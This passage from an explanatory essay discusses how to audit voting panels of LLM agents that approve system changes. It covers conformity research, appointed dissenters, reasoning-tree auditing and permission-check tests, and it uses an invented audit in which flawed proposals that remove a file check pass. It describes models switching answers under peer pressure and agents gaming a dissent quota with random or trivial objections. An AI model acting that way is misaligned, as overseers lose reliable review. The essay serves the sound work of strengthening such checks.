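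These gains are small. The best medical model had an error rate of about 16.9% alone, so adding four more models removed little more than half a percentage point. The method also used about 6,700 labelled questions to estimate which patterns of votes went with which answer, and most operators have far fewer labelled proposals. With 12 yes-or-no voters there are 4,096 possible patterns, many too rare to learn from, and the full set of 12 did worse than a smaller panel. Operators can still use seeded proposals to find two members that make the same errors, and replace one with an equally accurate model that makes different errors.

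The voting threshold limits how much one new member can change the result. In the invented audit, the five proposals that remove a file check each get nine private approvals, and seven are enough to pass. Replacing one approving member with a model that notices the flaw leaves eight approvals, so the proposals still pass. The operator would have to replace three approving members, set a stricter threshold, or make one well-supported objection enough to trigger a check.

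### Appointed dissenters

A simpler idea is to tell one member to argue against every proposal. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarises research on people, which found that a devil's advocate can improve a group's decisions. But people struggle to argue for views they don't hold, and their objections may be superficial.

Kumarappan and Mujoo's results appear to offer strong support. When three models gave Llama the same wrong answer in the user's message, it switched its answer on 75.75% of questions. When one of the three argued for the right answer instead, it switched on only 5.25%. Across all three message formats, the dissenter reduced switching by 54 to 73 percentage points.

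But their dissenter was always right, and Llama already knew the answers. Stating the right answer without an argument gave 80% to 90% of the benefit, so Llama was responding mostly to which answer had support. A mistaken dissenter might have swayed it about as much toward a wrong answer. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, a single correct ally didn't help on average. A member that opposes every proposal is also wrong 95% of the time if 95% of proposals are good.

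An appointed critic may also be slow to accept facts that contradict its position. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), one contradicting fact was enough to make a model abandon the role of defending a political statement, but a critic didn't abandon its role as completely when given facts that supported the statement. *Free-MAD* (2025) reports that telling agents to resist conformity can make them stubborn and less accurate on simple tasks.

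General instructions to be independent are weak too. When Hu and Qu told Qwen2.5-7B to "think independently" after it had changed its verdict to match others, it returned to its original verdict in 44% of cases, compared with 19% after a control instruction. The result varied between datasets. Kumarappan and Mujoo's best protective prompt reduced wrong switches by 65 points in the situation they designed it for, but by only 14 points when a single user asserted the wrong answer.

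A dissenter is probably most useful without a vote. It can look for the proposal's most serious flaw and quote the relevant passage, or report that it found none. The other members can then check the objection, and a poor one takes up some time but doesn't count against the proposal.

### Comparing the evidence

When members give reasons, their disagreements can be judged by those reasons instead of by counting votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang and colleagues split each agent's reasoning into steps and merge steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree that branches wherever the agents' reasoning diverges. At each branch, another model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, then chooses the better-supported side.

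Across four kinds of agent team and four tests, this was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate on average than a majority vote. The results are more informative when split into questions that the majority got right and questions that only a minority got right.

| Share of questions answered correctly | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (AMC) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority was right | 97.3% | 91.7% |
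| Majority was wrong, but a minority was right | 65.4% | 81.8% |

A majority vote would score 100% in the first row and 0% in the second, so the method loses some answers that voting would have kept. On GSM8K, the method is more accurate than voting unless first-row questions are more than about 24 times as common as second-row questions. On AMC, the threshold is about ten times. A panel that is nearly always right could exceed those ratios, and the method would then make it less accurate.

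The method used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a model that read all the reasoning. It can't help when every agent makes the same error, because the tree then has no branch to examine. This is another reason to collect private ballots first. In the invented audit, one member privately objects to each of the five proposals with the shared flaw. If that member sees nine approvals before it writes anything, it may never raise the objection.

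Ji and colleagues tried a simpler combination, adding a judge's ranking of the answers to the vote count. This raised accuracy on the same stored answers from 63.8% to about 71%. But the judge was least reliable when few of the answers were right, and on the hardest questions it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. An extra judge may therefore fail on the same proposals as the panel.

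### Checks by tools and later outcomes

A program that tries to open a forbidden file will expose the invented panel's blind spot no matter how many members approve the change. Any such check should run before the vote. Someone has to write it, though, and it catches only the failures that person thought of. Manrique and colleagues similarly recommend better models or better sources of fact over consensus.

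Later outcomes can reveal some of what the tests miss. An operator can record which approved changes caused faults or had to be reversed, and who voted for them. This record takes time to build, and it is one-sided because nobody learns what a rejected proposal would have done. Trying a sample of rejected changes in a copy of the system would fill part of that gap.

### Recording dissent without setting a target

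A panel should keep each member's private vote, the reasons for it and the reply to any objection. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026), software uses agents' reasoning and decisions to determine whether to decide a case, look for more information or escalate. A test on content moderation suggested that the structure of a disagreement can provide information beyond its size. For example, one objection about a missing permission check may deserve more attention than four votes against a proposal because of its style.

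Setting a target for the share of dissenting votes would be a mistake. If the invented panel's members met such a target by turning 15% of their approvals into rejections at random, their overall approval rate would fall from 98% to 83%, inside the range that Akkil and colleagues call healthy. They would approve 68% of bad proposals instead of 80%, but only 84% of good ones instead of 99%. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, would fall from about 1.5 to 0.5.

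Members could also meet the target by objecting to harmless details or by voting against proposals that are sure to pass. An operator who wants better dissent should track how many objections turn out to be correct and how many known flaws the members miss.

### The redesigned vote

For the invented panel, the operator first adds a test for file permissions. Members then vote privately, without seeing who wrote each proposal, and quote the text that prompted any objection. They discuss only the proposals that drew an objection, then vote privately again.

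If the audit's figures hold, the new test stops the five proposals with the shared flaw, and members approve only 10% of the other bad proposals on the first ballot, with none getting close to seven votes. The discussion could still raise that approval rate, so the evaluator has to test the whole procedure again. The evaluator also needs new bad proposals for this, because the operator designed the changes around flaws that the old ones revealed.

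### Full and minimal audits

A full audit makes sense when a wrong approval would be hard to reverse and no later check would catch it, as with payments, access permissions or the release of software that others depend on. It also makes sense for votes that the members stand to gain from, and for votes that change the panel's own rules, since these changes can weaken the checks on later votes.

For other panels, a minimal audit uses about 30 bad and 30 good proposals in two conditions, the live arrangement and private ballots with authors hidden. With ten members, that takes 1,200 votes. The evaluator compares the conditions proposal by proposal. If members reject nearly all the bad proposals and approve nearly all the good ones in both conditions, the audit can stop. If they approve many bad ones in both, the operator should look at the members themselves and add outside checks. If they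 approve many bad ones only in the live arrangement, something in that arrangement is changing their votes, and the evaluator can test combinations of its features to find the cause.
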